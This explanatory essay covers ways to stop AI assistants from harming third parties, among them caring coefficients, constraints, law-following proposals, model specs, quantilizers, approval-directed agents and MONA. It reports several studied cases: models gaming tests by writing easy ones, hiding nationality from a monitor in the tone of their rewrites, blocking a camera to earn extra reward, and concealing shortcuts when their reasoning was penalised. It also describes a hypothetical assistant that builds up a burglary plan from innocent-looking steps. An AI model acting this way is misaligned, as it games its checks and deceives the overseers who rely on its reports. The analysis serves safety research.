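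final reward = α₁ × own reward + γ × α₂ × Σ P(*V*) × *V*(*s*′)

Here *s*′ is the state the agent leaves behind. Each *V* is a possible account of how well others can expect to do from that state, and P(*V*) is the probability that it is right. γ is the usual discount for later rewards. The *caring coefficients* are α₁, which sets how much the agent's own reward counts, and α₂, which sets how much other people's prospects count. When α₂ is zero, the agent considers only its own reward, as before.

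In one of their experiments, two agents each need to make a box in a factory with one key. Each step subtracts a point.

| Value of α₂ | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

A selfish first agent leaves with the key. If it has even slight concern for the second agent, it returns the key, losing one extra point but saving the other agent 90. If the weight on that concern is above 1, the first agent lets the other go first, which shifts the loss to itself without improving the total.

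In the four-plan example, suppose the burglary harms Jake by 10 points, the other plans harm nobody, and α₁ is 1. The burglary then scores 9 − 10α₂, and the club beats it once α₂ is above 0.2. Unlike raising λ, raising α₂ further never pushes the assistant towards the walking group or inaction, because the club doesn't harm Jake. The α₂ term also penalizes Frank's thefts from the shop if the comparison is with a world where nobody steals, and it never penalizes his recovery.

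An agent can also give too much weight to others. In another example from *Be Considerate*, an agent can take a short cut through a neighbour's garden. It walks round if its coefficient for the neighbour is 1, but if the coefficient is 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, and a third agent then has to take the long way too. Similarly, a care robot with a high enough α₂ might neglect Frank to run errands for Jake. To prevent this, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues offer a version that replaces *V*(*s*′) with the smaller of *V*(*s*′) and *V*(*s*₀), where *s*₀ is the starting state. The agent then loses points for leaving others worse off than they were at the start but earns none for leaving them better off. They admit that an agent might still do harm and then just enough good to make up for it, so the robot could rob Jake and then anonymously do him a favour of equal value.

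The method depends on knowing who is affected and how much they mind, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how to obtain realistic estimates. They suggest observation, simulation or asking many people, and note that different people's rewards may be on very different scales, an old problem in philosophy. If the robot accepted Frank's view that only the insurance company suffers, it might put Jake's loss at 1 instead of 10, and α₂ would have to exceed 2 to prevent the burglary. It might also overlook the library's readers, whom insurance would not compensate for losing *Don Quixote*.

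*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) has the agent estimate what it would gain or lose in other people's place, so it doesn't have to learn their values. That works if they want roughly what the agent is rewarded for. A robot rewarded only for health would count almost no harm from the theft, because losing some jewels hardly affects Jake's blood pressure. The robot could use a language model to predict that Jake will mind, but it would still have to guess how many points of Frank's health that is worth.

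## Can fixed rules and a limited scope bound it?

A designer doesn't have to decide how many points of Frank's health Jake's jewels are worth if the robot may not take them at all. A penalty puts a price on harm, and a large enough benefit can always pay it. A *constraint* is a limit that no benefit can buy off. In its usual mathematical form, the assistant picks the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep every expected cost under a cap:

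maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost *i*] ≤ *d*ᵢ for every *i*

E is the expected value, each cost measures one kind of harm, and *d*ᵢ is the cap on that harm. Computer scientists call this a *constrained Markov decision process*.

Suppose the retired burglar's assistant has one constraint, that its plan must cause zero harm to other people. It has to drop the burglary, and the best of the three remaining plans is the lock-picking club, with 7.0 points. The assistant would still choose the club if the burglary were worth 30 points instead of 9. No one needs to find a λ between 0.25 and 2.2, either.

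But a cap of zero, taken literally, would also rule out the club, because a man on his way there might step in front of a cyclist. The cap therefore has to be slightly above zero, and an assistant that maximises its score will use all the harm the cap allows. Suppose the burglary harms Jake by 10 points and the cap on expected harm is 0.1. The assistant can then choose at random, with a 1% chance of the burglary and a 99% chance of the club. The expected harm is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, which is just within the cap, and the expected health gain rises from 7.00 to 7.02. It would be safer to apply the limit to each plan separately and reject any plan that is likely to do someone else serious harm, even if the average harm across the lottery is within the cap.

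### The night swim

A fifth option for the burglar is swimming alone in the lake after dark, when he loves having it to himself. This would do him 10 points of good, and there is a 90% chance that he keeps it up, so the expected gain is 9.0 points. There is also a one in 1,000 chance that he drowns. If we count drowning as a loss of 1,000 points, the expected gain falls to 8.0.

| Plan | Expected health gain | Harm to others | His risk of death |
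|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 3.0 | Negligible | Negligible |
| Walking group | 4.8 | Negligible | Negligible |
| Lock-picking club | 7.0 | Negligible | Negligible |
| Night swimming alone | 8.0 | Negligible | 1 in 1,000 |
| Real burglary | 9.0 | 10 points | Negligible |

The rule against harming others allows the swim, which now beats the club. The 8.0 already includes the danger to the user. But if a thousand people like him followed the same advice, about one would drown, and many families would not accept that for one extra point of health. The designer therefore needs a separate cap on the user's own risk. A cap of one in 10,000, for instance, excludes the swim, and the assistant goes back to encouraging the club.

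This cap is harder to set than the one that protects Jake. Digging a flower bed can bring on a heart attack, and sitting in an armchair all year is bad for the heart too, so a cap of zero would rule out everything. But a cap gives the assistant a reason to look for a safer version of the same pleasure. If a swimming partner brought the risk below one in 10,000, the cap would allow the swim, which would probably still be better than the club.

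### Would obeying the law be enough?

The law is a ready-made set of limits, and it protects many people a designer would never think of. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey it. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) describes the core of the idea as a duty to refuse to act illegally for the people an agent works for. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, are particularly worried about agents with government power. The proposal is mainly about agents that can do a human expert's computer work, but the same rule would stop a care robot from opening Jake's safe.

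One objection is that a robot has no law to obey, because laws impose duties on persons and an AI agent isn't one. O'Keefe concedes that, for now, telling an agent to be law-abiding is as empty as telling a cow to be. The proposed answer is to give agents legal duties without the full rights of a person. In a critical evaluation of the proposal, *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) calls this its central innovation. An earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 1*, avoids the problem by having the system obey laws as if it were a human subject to them. That is enough for Jake, who needs the robot to refuse and cares less about whether a court could later find it in breach of a duty.

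The more serious problem is that the law permits a lot of harm. Suppose the assistant encourages the burglar to pursue a lawful feud with Jake instead. He walks to the building site every morning to photograph it, studies the planning rules, attends every council meeting and files a complaint a week. The feud would be good for his fitness, memory and social life, but it might harm Jake more than losing the jewels did. Swimming alone at night is dangerous, but it is also legal in many places. The law also forbids some things that hardly anyone minds. If the bird lover's quickest way to the herons crosses the corner of a farmer's field, an assistant that strictly follows the law might have to send her round by the road.

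An assistant that only talks isn't exempt, since encouraging or helping a burglar is a crime in most countries. But those offences usually depend on what the helper knew or intended. The months-long plan of evening walks, alarm-spotting exercises and chats with the security guard may contain no illegal suggestion, and a program that keeps whatever holds its user's interest may not intend anything.

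The film shows a different weakness, which is that the user can decline the rules. The robot offers to add state and federal law to its programming, but Frank wants to break the law and turns the offer down. *Law-Following AI 1* avoids this problem by defining a law-following system as one that obeys the law whether or not the human it works for wants it to. In practice, whoever builds the robot has to prevent Frank from declining or removing the rule.

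The proposal is still at an early stage. More than forty scholars of law, computer science and related fields discussed it in August 2025. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarise their ideas but are not meant as a statement of consensus.

### What developers ask of their models

AI companies already publish rules of this kind for their models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sorts instructions into levels of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. The top level consists of *root* rules, which only OpenAI can write and nobody can switch off in a conversation. The lower levels are, in order, OpenAI's system-level rules, instructions from an app's developer, instructions from the user, and *guidelines*, which a model can set aside when the context suggests that the user would want it to.

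Most of the root rules are prohibitions, including one against breaking the law. If Frank's robot worked this way, "Leave it as it is" would have no effect. Hunter's instruction to improve his father's health would also rank below the law, whereas Burton and colleagues describe a robot that ranks Frank's health above everything else. When two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing. Doing nothing is a sensible default when the task is a burglary, but it is riskier for a carer, whose patient may need help.

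OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of an action, and that care includes attending to the circumstances of the people the action affects, who in this case include Jake.

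The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in practice. But OpenAI has moved its principle on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, so a user can now explicitly waive it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though when he consulted an AI model, its answer was that the change made no practical difference. Frank could tell such an assistant to disregard side effects, but he still couldn't exempt it from the law.

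The new version also adds a note that a model should not get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly, which might protect Jake better. An assistant that coaches Frank to steal because it is not allowed to steal itself is arguably doing that.

OpenAI also limits how far an assistant may extend its own job. Its *Model Release Notes* describe a September 2025 principle that compares the assistant to a consultant with an agreed scope of work. The assistant may act only if the user has agreed, explicitly or implicitly, to the actions, subgoals and costs. It should also prefer reversible actions and disclose irreversible ones. Under this principle, a robot hired to supervise hikes couldn't quietly move on to picking locks and then opening safes. But it could do these things with its user's agreement, and Frank would agree at once.

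In October 2025, OpenAI extended its guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania. It also added a root-level section, "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. Both changes are relevant to the users whose late-night projects cut them off from ordinary life. OpenAI also writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. This aim is close to a wellbeing objective, so Jake's protection depends on the rules that constrain it.

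Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. The constitution absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. Burglary isn't one of them, but Claude is supposed to refuse to help with it because it harms others. Anthropic asks Claude not to manipulate people or tell even white lies, which would rule out the robot's story about its memory and the kind lie to the widow with dementia. Claude should accept a user's reliance on it only if the user would endorse that on reflection. When a legal activity endangers only the person who wants to do it, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh that person's welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. This is more permissive about the night swim than a cap of one in 10,000.

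A published rule helps only if the model follows it. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested six OpenAI models on 596 short conversations, each built around one clause of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking, one of the six, graded all the answers from 1 to 7, and a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Many of the failures probably did little harm, since one example prompt tests only whether a chatbot required to answer in a single haiku writes just one. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The grader was also the model with the highest score, which is another small reason for caution.

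The test leaves out the important cases for a health coach. It used everyday text requests, with no attempts to trick the model and no tasks in which the model acts on its own. A coach that slowly drifts from locks to alarms over three months could still get a perfect score. OpenAI has also released newer models since the test.

### What governments require

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. One ban covers systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to substantially distort people's behaviour. Another covers systems that substantially distort behaviour by exploiting a person's age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm to the user or someone else.

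The film's robot would be a hard case. Its story about being wiped is a deceptive technique, but it only got Frank to take a walk. The burglary did significant harm, but the robot's maker could argue that the robot hadn't distorted Frank's behaviour, because he had wanted to burgle houses all his life. A prosecutor's best reply would be that the robot exploited his dementia.

American states have concentrated on companion chatbots. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to make clear that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. New York has had a similar law since November 2025, which requires regular reminders to all users that they are not talking to a human. These laws deal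 with deception, dependence and suicide, but they would not stop a companion from recommending a dangerous hobby to a healthy adult.

### Testing written rules on robots from fiction

In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) asked whether written rules would make a robot behave better than robots in films and books do. They had a language model recall important decisions made by a robot or AI in 824 works, most of them science fiction, and write alternatives to each. This produced 9,056 questions and 53,384 possible answers. Three people labelled the answers to 51 of the questions as desirable or not, and the main results use the 189 answers they all agreed on.

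The fictional machines' decisions matched the human judgements 21.2% of the time. The researchers then tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with and without a set of rules, which they call a constitution. They also repeated the test with an adversarial instruction to swap good and bad.

| Rules given to the model | Agreement with people | With the adversarial prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 23.3% |
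| "Do what is best for humanity" | 91.0% | 44.4% |
| Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| The Three Laws after one automatic revision | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| 128 rules drawn from fiction, after ten revisions | 91.5% | 92.3% |

The two headline results come from different sets of rules. The revised Three Laws reached 95.8% agreement in normal use, but their score fell sharply under the adversarial prompt. The 92.3% agreement under attack came from a set of about 309,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel, which few families would read before buying a robot. Sermanet and colleagues also point out that part of the gain over having no rules comes from how they worded the questions. They asked the model without rules whether an answer was desirable, and the model with rules whether the answer broke them, which is usually an easier question.

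Their explanation of the pattern is useful for a care robot. A rule such as "do what is best for humanity" depends on the model's idea of what is good, so a prompt that reverses that idea reverses the rule too. A rule against leaving a fenced area needs no such judgement, which makes it much harder to argue away. For the burglar's assistant, "do not harm others" depends on the model's idea of harm, while "never propose an activity on private property without the owner's permission" leaves less to judgement. That makes the property rule harder to argue away, but it does not cover the feud at the council.

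The test is weak evidence about a case as subtle as Frank's. Its 51 questions came from six works, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and some of the choices are as obvious as whether to launch a nuclear strike. The model also only had to judge answers, not act on them. In workplace scenarios tested by Li and colleagues, most models could recognise their own violations as unethical but had committed them anyway.

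Sermanet and colleagues also had a language model sort the reasons for bad decisions across 13,058 fictional moments. The most common reason was misinterpreted instructions (14.8%), followed by utilitarian calculation (14.6%). They argue that plots about misinterpreted instructions are unrealistic because modern models rarely misunderstand instructions so badly. Frank's robot understands its instructions well, though, and its problem is closer to utilitarian calculation.

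### Fewer options, or a weaker search

A designer can also limit what the assistant can choose. Researchers wrote all the suggestions in HeartSteps, an app that decides when to prompt someone to walk, beforehand. It will therefore never suggest a burglary, but it also won't suggest the herons unless a researcher thought to include them.

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a compromise called a *quantilizer*. It starts with a set of ordinary actions, such as the suggestions human carers make, and how often people take each one. It ranks the actions by expected benefit, keeps the best fraction *q* (the best tenth if *q* = 0.1), and picks one of those at random, with more common actions proportionally more likely to be picked.

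Because the quantilizer spreads its choices over a fraction *q* of what carers do, it can't make any suggestion more than 1/*q* times as often as they do. For any kind of harm that never counts as less than zero, it follows that

expected harm ≤ (1/*q*) × carers' expected harm

If carers encourage a crime once in 10,000 cases, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 does so at most once in 1,000. The same tenfold limit applies to every kind of harm, so the designer doesn't have to list crimes or even think of them.

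Suppose carers make 10,000 suggestions to men like the retired burglar. They propose gardening 5,000 times, the walking group 4,000 times, the lock-picking club 990 times, night swimming 9 times and burglary once.

| *q* | Average health gain | Chance of night swimming | Chance of burglary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the carers) | 4.1 | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 5.2 | 0.18% | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 7.0 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
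| 0.01 | 7.1 | 9% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 8.1 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 9.0 | 0% | 100% |

In this example, going from copying the carers to *q* = 0.1 adds 2.9 points of health. Lowering *q* to 0.01 adds only 0.1 points more and makes both the swim and the burglary ten times as likely. At 0.0001, the quantilizer always picks the highest-scoring suggestion, and the bound no longer rules anything out.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. One is that the carers' record is accurate, even for unusual patients such as former burglars, whose carers may hear many more criminal ideas than average. Another is that a suggestion does about as much harm when it comes from the assistant as when it comes from a carer. That could easily fail, because a carer who jokes about robbing Jake will probably drop the subject, while a robot may return the next day with a plan for the robbery.

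The risk also grows with the number of choices the assistant makes. At a risk of one in 1,000 per suggestion, a company whose assistant makes one suggestion a week to each of 100,000 users could be encouraging 100 crimes a week. And if the assistant picks each step of a plan separately, the factors multiply. With *q* = 0.1, a sequence of three steps can become up to 1,000 times as common as it is among carers, so the assistant could combine the evening walks, the alarm exercise and the friendly guard far more often than any carer would. To avoid this, the quantilizer has to rank whole plans, which requires knowing how often carers follow each one.

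### When do limits become paternalistic?

One objection to rules and caps is that the assistant is overruling an adult about his own life. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) simulates a robot that has to weigh wellbeing against autonomy in an everyday case. An old person postpones a reminder to take medicine, then acknowledges it without taking the medicine. The robot can remind them again, record the missed dose, or alert a care worker elsewhere.

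The robot has two fixed rules. It must obey the resident, and it must report a dose that the resident acknowledged but did not take. It can make an exception to a rule if similar cases judged by an experienced elder-care practitioner support the exception and if it fits the robot's "character". The character is a group of settings for the weight given to wellbeing, the weight given to autonomy and the level of risk accepted. A care home could therefore adjust the robot to its own standards without rewriting the rules.

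Ramanayake and Nallur compared robots with four different characters in six cases, which differed in how important the medicine was and how many doses the resident had already missed. When missing a dose could be fatal, as with insulin, all four robots alerted the care worker. With a painkiller and no earlier missed doses, two eventually just recorded the missed dose, and the one that put wellbeing first called the care worker after the resident had broken their word twice. The fourth favored autonomy but avoided risk, so it kept reminding the resident.

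Two ethicists rated the results from 1 to 5, and 47 of the 48 ratings were 3 or higher. The other was a 2, for a robot that kept reminding a resident who had already missed two doses of an unimportant medicine. Its designers had counted each reminder as only a small intrusion, but a robot that accepts a refusal and then keeps asking all afternoon isn't obviously less paternalistic than one that makes a phone call. The simulation was deliberately simple, and the ethicists took each robot's character into account, so the ratings partly measure whether the robots acted consistently with their characters. Still, the design handles exceptions better than a rigid rule would, and like HeartSteps, it can't end up encouraging a heist because it can do only a few things.

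The cap on night swimming is open to the charge of paternalism, unlike the rule against helping to rob Jake, which protects Jake. A competent man may prefer the lake at midnight to several more years of safe clubs, and it is hard to see what entitles a robot to disagree. OpenAI said in 2025 that it puts as many instructions as possible at the lowest level of authority, partly to avoid being paternalistic. The 2026 version of its guidance, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, allows a model to raise considerations that might make users reconsider, but not to treat its guess about what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. On that view, the assistant should tell the swimmer about the risk and then leave the choice to him.

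The cap's effect depends a lot on whether it covers only what the assistant proposes or also what it will discuss. If the assistant never proposes a night swim, the man loses very little, since he knows about the lake and can decide to swim without a suggestion. But if he has already decided to go and the assistant refuses to talk about cold water or suggest a float and a light, the rule makes him less safe without stopping him. The cap therefore makes more sense as a limit on the assistant's own proposals that the man can lift. The limit that protects Jake should cover help as well as proposals, and the user should not be able to lift it.

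But a cap that the user can lift gives the assistant a reason to get him to lift it. The swim scores 8.0 and the club 7.0, so an assistant that maximises his health gains a point if he changes his mind. It could change his mind without lying, just by bringing up his old swimming medals every evening. The designer would have to forbid the assistant from trying to get its own limits lifted, and decide whether a man who is losing his memory can lift the cap without someone else's consent.

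## Whose approval should a strategy need?

A designer can make the assistant ask for approval instead of setting a penalty for every harm or writing a rule against it. An *approval mechanism* is a procedure that lets an action go ahead, or rewards it, only if a designated person endorses it. That person can judge a plan that nobody foresaw, such as a burglary that is good for Frank's memory. But the obvious person to ask is the user, and asking Frank would not prevent the burglary because he approves of it.

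Suppose the retired burglar's assistant shows its four plans to one person, then chooses the healthiest one that person accepts. The burglar rejects only gardening, which bores him. His son rejects any plan involving locks. His doctor accepts any legal hobby, and Jake rejects only plans that involve robbing him.

| Plan | Expected health gain | Burglar | Son | Doctor | Jake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
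| Gardening | 3.0 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Walking group | 4.8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lock-picking club | 7.0 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Real burglary | 9.0 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Assistant's choice | | Burglary | Walking group | Club | Club |

If all four people must agree, the assistant chooses the walking group because the son objects to the club. His father then ends up 2.2 points worse off than he would with the club, and Jake is no safer.

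Jake has the best reason to object to the burglary, but an assistant usually can't ask people like him. It may not know in advance who a plan will hurt, so it has to predict what they would say. That is easy for a burglary, but Jake would also veto the burglar's complaints to the council about his building site, and nobody needs a developer's permission to complain. A veto for third parties therefore has to be limited to certain wrongs, such as theft and injury, and it then works much like a rule that no approver may waive.

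The son set the goal, but his interests differ from his father's. In the film, Hunter is tired of visiting every week, so he might approve of anything that keeps Frank busy. Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, reviewed 248 publications and sorted the issues by whom they affect: people receiving care, people providing it (including relatives), and society. They list conflicts between these groups among the unsettled questions. They describe the arguments without weighing them, so a designer can't use the review to decide whose wishes should take priority.

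Draper and Sorell reported in 2017 on 21 focus groups of older people, relatives who care for them and professional carers in France, the Netherlands and Britain. The groups discussed cases in which an older person and someone else disagreed about how to use a robot. They mostly favoured persuasion and compromise, and tended to put the older person's autonomy first, except in some cases where safety was at stake. They also thought an agreement made before the robot arrived could help. Frank had no such agreement, because his son turned up with the robot.

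The doctor can judge how a plan will affect the burglar's health, but the problem with the burglary has nothing to do with his health. A doctor who didn't know he was a burglar might also see nothing odd in a memory exercise about alarms.

### Acting on an overseer's judgement

In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested building an agent that estimates how highly a particular person, the overseer, would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called such an agent *approval-directed*, in contrast to a goal-directed agent, which takes the action it expects to have the best outcome.

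If the son is the overseer, an approval-directed assistant would reject the burglary even if it was certain that the burglary would improve his father's health. The son doesn't have to think of burglary beforehand, because the assistant only has to predict what he would say about it. An overseer doesn't have to think of the good plans either. The bird lover's daughter might never come up with the herons, but she would rate the idea highly once she understood it.

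The drawback is that the assistant can't use a plan whose merits the overseer doesn't see. An approval-directed chess program would play moves that look good to its overseer, even if it could find better ones. If the son wrongly believes that excitement is bad for people with dementia, his father misses out on the club.

Christiano's main argument for accepting this limit is that mistakes do less damage. If the overseer is tired and rates plans superficially, the assistant becomes mediocre, whereas a goal-directed assistant may use all its ability to raise a health score that its designer got wrong. The argument is persuasive for an assistant that considers a few ordinary suggestions. But an assistant that compares thousands will tend to find the ones the overseer overrates, including some whose descriptions happen to mislead him. Christiano wanted overseers to become more capable along with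 the agents, partly by using earlier agents as helpers. Hunter has no such helper, and a current language model already knows far more medicine than he is likely to know.

Overseers also have to rate actions by how good or bad they are, rather than only marking the best one. Christiano imagines an agent approaching a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. It believes the overseer knows whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer gives the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so the agent drives across. If the overseer would instead give −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, the expected rating for crossing is 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, and the agent takes the detour. Similarly, if a son only ticked the best plan on a list, the assistant couldn't tell how much he minds a small chance of his father drowning.

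Training a chatbot on users' ratings is a much cruder version of this idea, because the ratings are quick reactions and they come from the user.

### Training one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turned a similar idea into a training method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designer wouldn't want, through several steps that work only in combination.

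Where ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, MONA credits it with only two things:

score = *r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*)

*r*ᴵ is the immediate reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate, made in advance, of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Later outcomes don't affect either term. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only one whose steps make sense to the overseer.

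Suppose the burglar's assistant has to suggest a walk for this evening, either in the park or past Jake's house. The walk past the house is a little less healthy, but it could lead to a burglary.

| | Park | Past Jake's house |
|---|---|---|
| Health gained this evening | 2 | 1 |
| Health that would follow later | 5 | 9 |
| Son's estimate of the later benefit | 3 | 3 |
| Burglar's estimate of the later benefit | 1 | 8 |

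In ordinary training, the park totals 2 + 5 = 7 and Jake's house totals 1 + 9 = 10, so training favours Jake's house. With the son as overseer, MONA's totals are 2 + 3 = 5 for the park and 1 + 3 = 4 for Jake's house, so it favours the park. The son doesn't have to suspect a burglary. He sees equal promise in both walks, so the assistant gains nothing by preparing one. With the burglar as overseer, the scores are 3 and 9, and MONA trains the assistant to prepare the burglary.

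Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model hardly ever triggered the monitor but scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its rewrites. In one example, it described an English applicant's finances more gloomily than those of a Welsh applicant with identical figures.

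The MONA model received the same rewards for each step. It scored about as well as is possible without knowing the applicant's nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not change its decisions. The gloomy summary is like the walk past Jake's house, because it looks harmless to anyone checking it and matters only because of the next step.

In another setting, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, so it got higher measured scores than the MONA model but did worse on tests it hadn't written.

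In the remaining setting, a small grid, an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects this, so the agent can earn a second point by blocking the camera first. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, analysed the original team's released results, then replaced the perfect overseer with one that learned from examples what to approve.

| Training | Cheated | Did as intended |
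|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned overseer (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is less reassuring than it looks. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and it failed at nearly everything, so it had little opportunity to cheat. Longer training might make the agent useful, or it might bring the cheating back. Real families are much more like the learned overseer than the perfect one.

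The overseer's judgement must also not depend on how things turn out. When Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish each loan case and used its result as the approval for the summary, the model went back to hiding nationality in its tone. Similarly, if the son based his approval on his father's health a month later, he would rate the walk past Jake's house highly whenever a successful burglary followed. The opt-in wellbeing mode that Anderson and colleagues propose would lack this protection because it learns from outcomes.

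MONA reduces performance. In 2016 the program AlphaGo, playing the champion Lee Sedol, made a move that baffled experts, who later recognised it as brilliant. MONA would probably not teach a program to play such a move because the overseer wouldn't see its point. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct. A care assistant trained with MONA could likewise fail to suggest an odd but excellent hobby. It could explain the hobby's benefits to the overseer first, but then training would also reward persuasive explanations.

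The method doesn't prevent a bad action that succeeds in a single step, such as flattering the son today to win his approval. It also applies only to training, so it wouldn't stop an existing agent from planning far ahead when it follows Hunter's written instructions.

### A step, a plan or a kind of means

Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step as large as the overseer can judge accurately. Suppose the assistant is planning a burglary and asks the son to approve one suggestion at a time. Steps that small are easy to judge but nearly useless.

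| Suggestion | Benefit the son hears about | Purpose in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Evening walks in a wealthy area | Exercise | Choosing a house |
| Remembering which houses have alarms | Memory practice | Finding the easiest way in |
| Chatting with the security guard | Company | Learning when he makes his rounds |
| Practising on a particular lock | Nimble fingers | Opening Jake's door |

The son would probably approve all four suggestions if he knew only their benefits, but reject them if he also knew their purposes. The benefits are real, so the assistant hasn't told him anything false. A duty to disclose the purpose of each step would protect Jake much better than a ban on lying.

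But a developer must enforce such a duty carefully. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that penalising a model's written reasoning in a small training run raised the share of shortcuts it didn't mention from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Disclosure also fails when the assistant has no purpose to disclose. An assistant that keeps whichever suggestions hold the burglar's interest could truthfully explain that it suggested this walk because he enjoyed a similar one last week. The son would do better to see a month of suggestions on one page, because wealthy streets, alarms, a guard's timetable and a particular lock look worrying together, whether or not anyone intended a burglary.

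Approving a whole plan in advance has a different weakness, because plans change. The son might approve a lock-picking club in March and know nothing about the walks the assistant adds in May. The assistant would have to ask him again whenever it added something he couldn't have expected from the original plan.

He could also approve kinds of methods. The assistant might ask once whether it may use his father's love of locks, and the son might agree to clubs, puzzles and museum visits but exclude anything involving other people's homes. He would then have few decisions to make, and the assistant could still find things he wouldn't have thought of. This works best when the assistant must ask about each old passion separately, because general permission to use his father's interests would include burglary.

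### Approving without reading

Asking users to make a few decisions is better than asking them to make many, because people stop reading the requests when there are too many. The best recent evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users no longer pay close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, but that figure alone is weak evidence of inattention because most requests are probably harmless.

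The software blog Hyrax reports a more informative test from the same company. Testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If a plan needed four dangerous commands, each with a 13.6% chance of being caught, all four would get through 56% of the time. If the chance were 5%, they would get through 81% of the time.

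Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, compared with 3% of requests to approve a single action. Hyrax infers that people read plans carefully and approve single actions without much attention. This is plausible, but a programmer may reject a plan because she wants the work done differently, not because she has noticed a danger. Anthropic also benefits if its agents can work longer without stopping to ask. And a son reading about his father may pay more attention than a programmer reading her fortieth command.

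An automatic checker caught 89% of the same dangerous commands and did no worse as a session went on. A care assistant could therefore leave routine checks to a program and ask the son to review only whole plans. But the program would need to know about the burglar's past, because a walk past Jake's house is suspicious only for some people, unlike a command that deletes files, which is dangerous whoever runs it.

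### Robots that refuse

A robot can also refuse to cooperate. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) takes this idea from guide dogs, whose trainers teach them to disobey unsafe commands. In the paper's example, Mohammed, a care-home resident with breathing problems and depression, asks a robot to help him relax by fetching a bag that may contain cigarettes, although the home forbids smoking.

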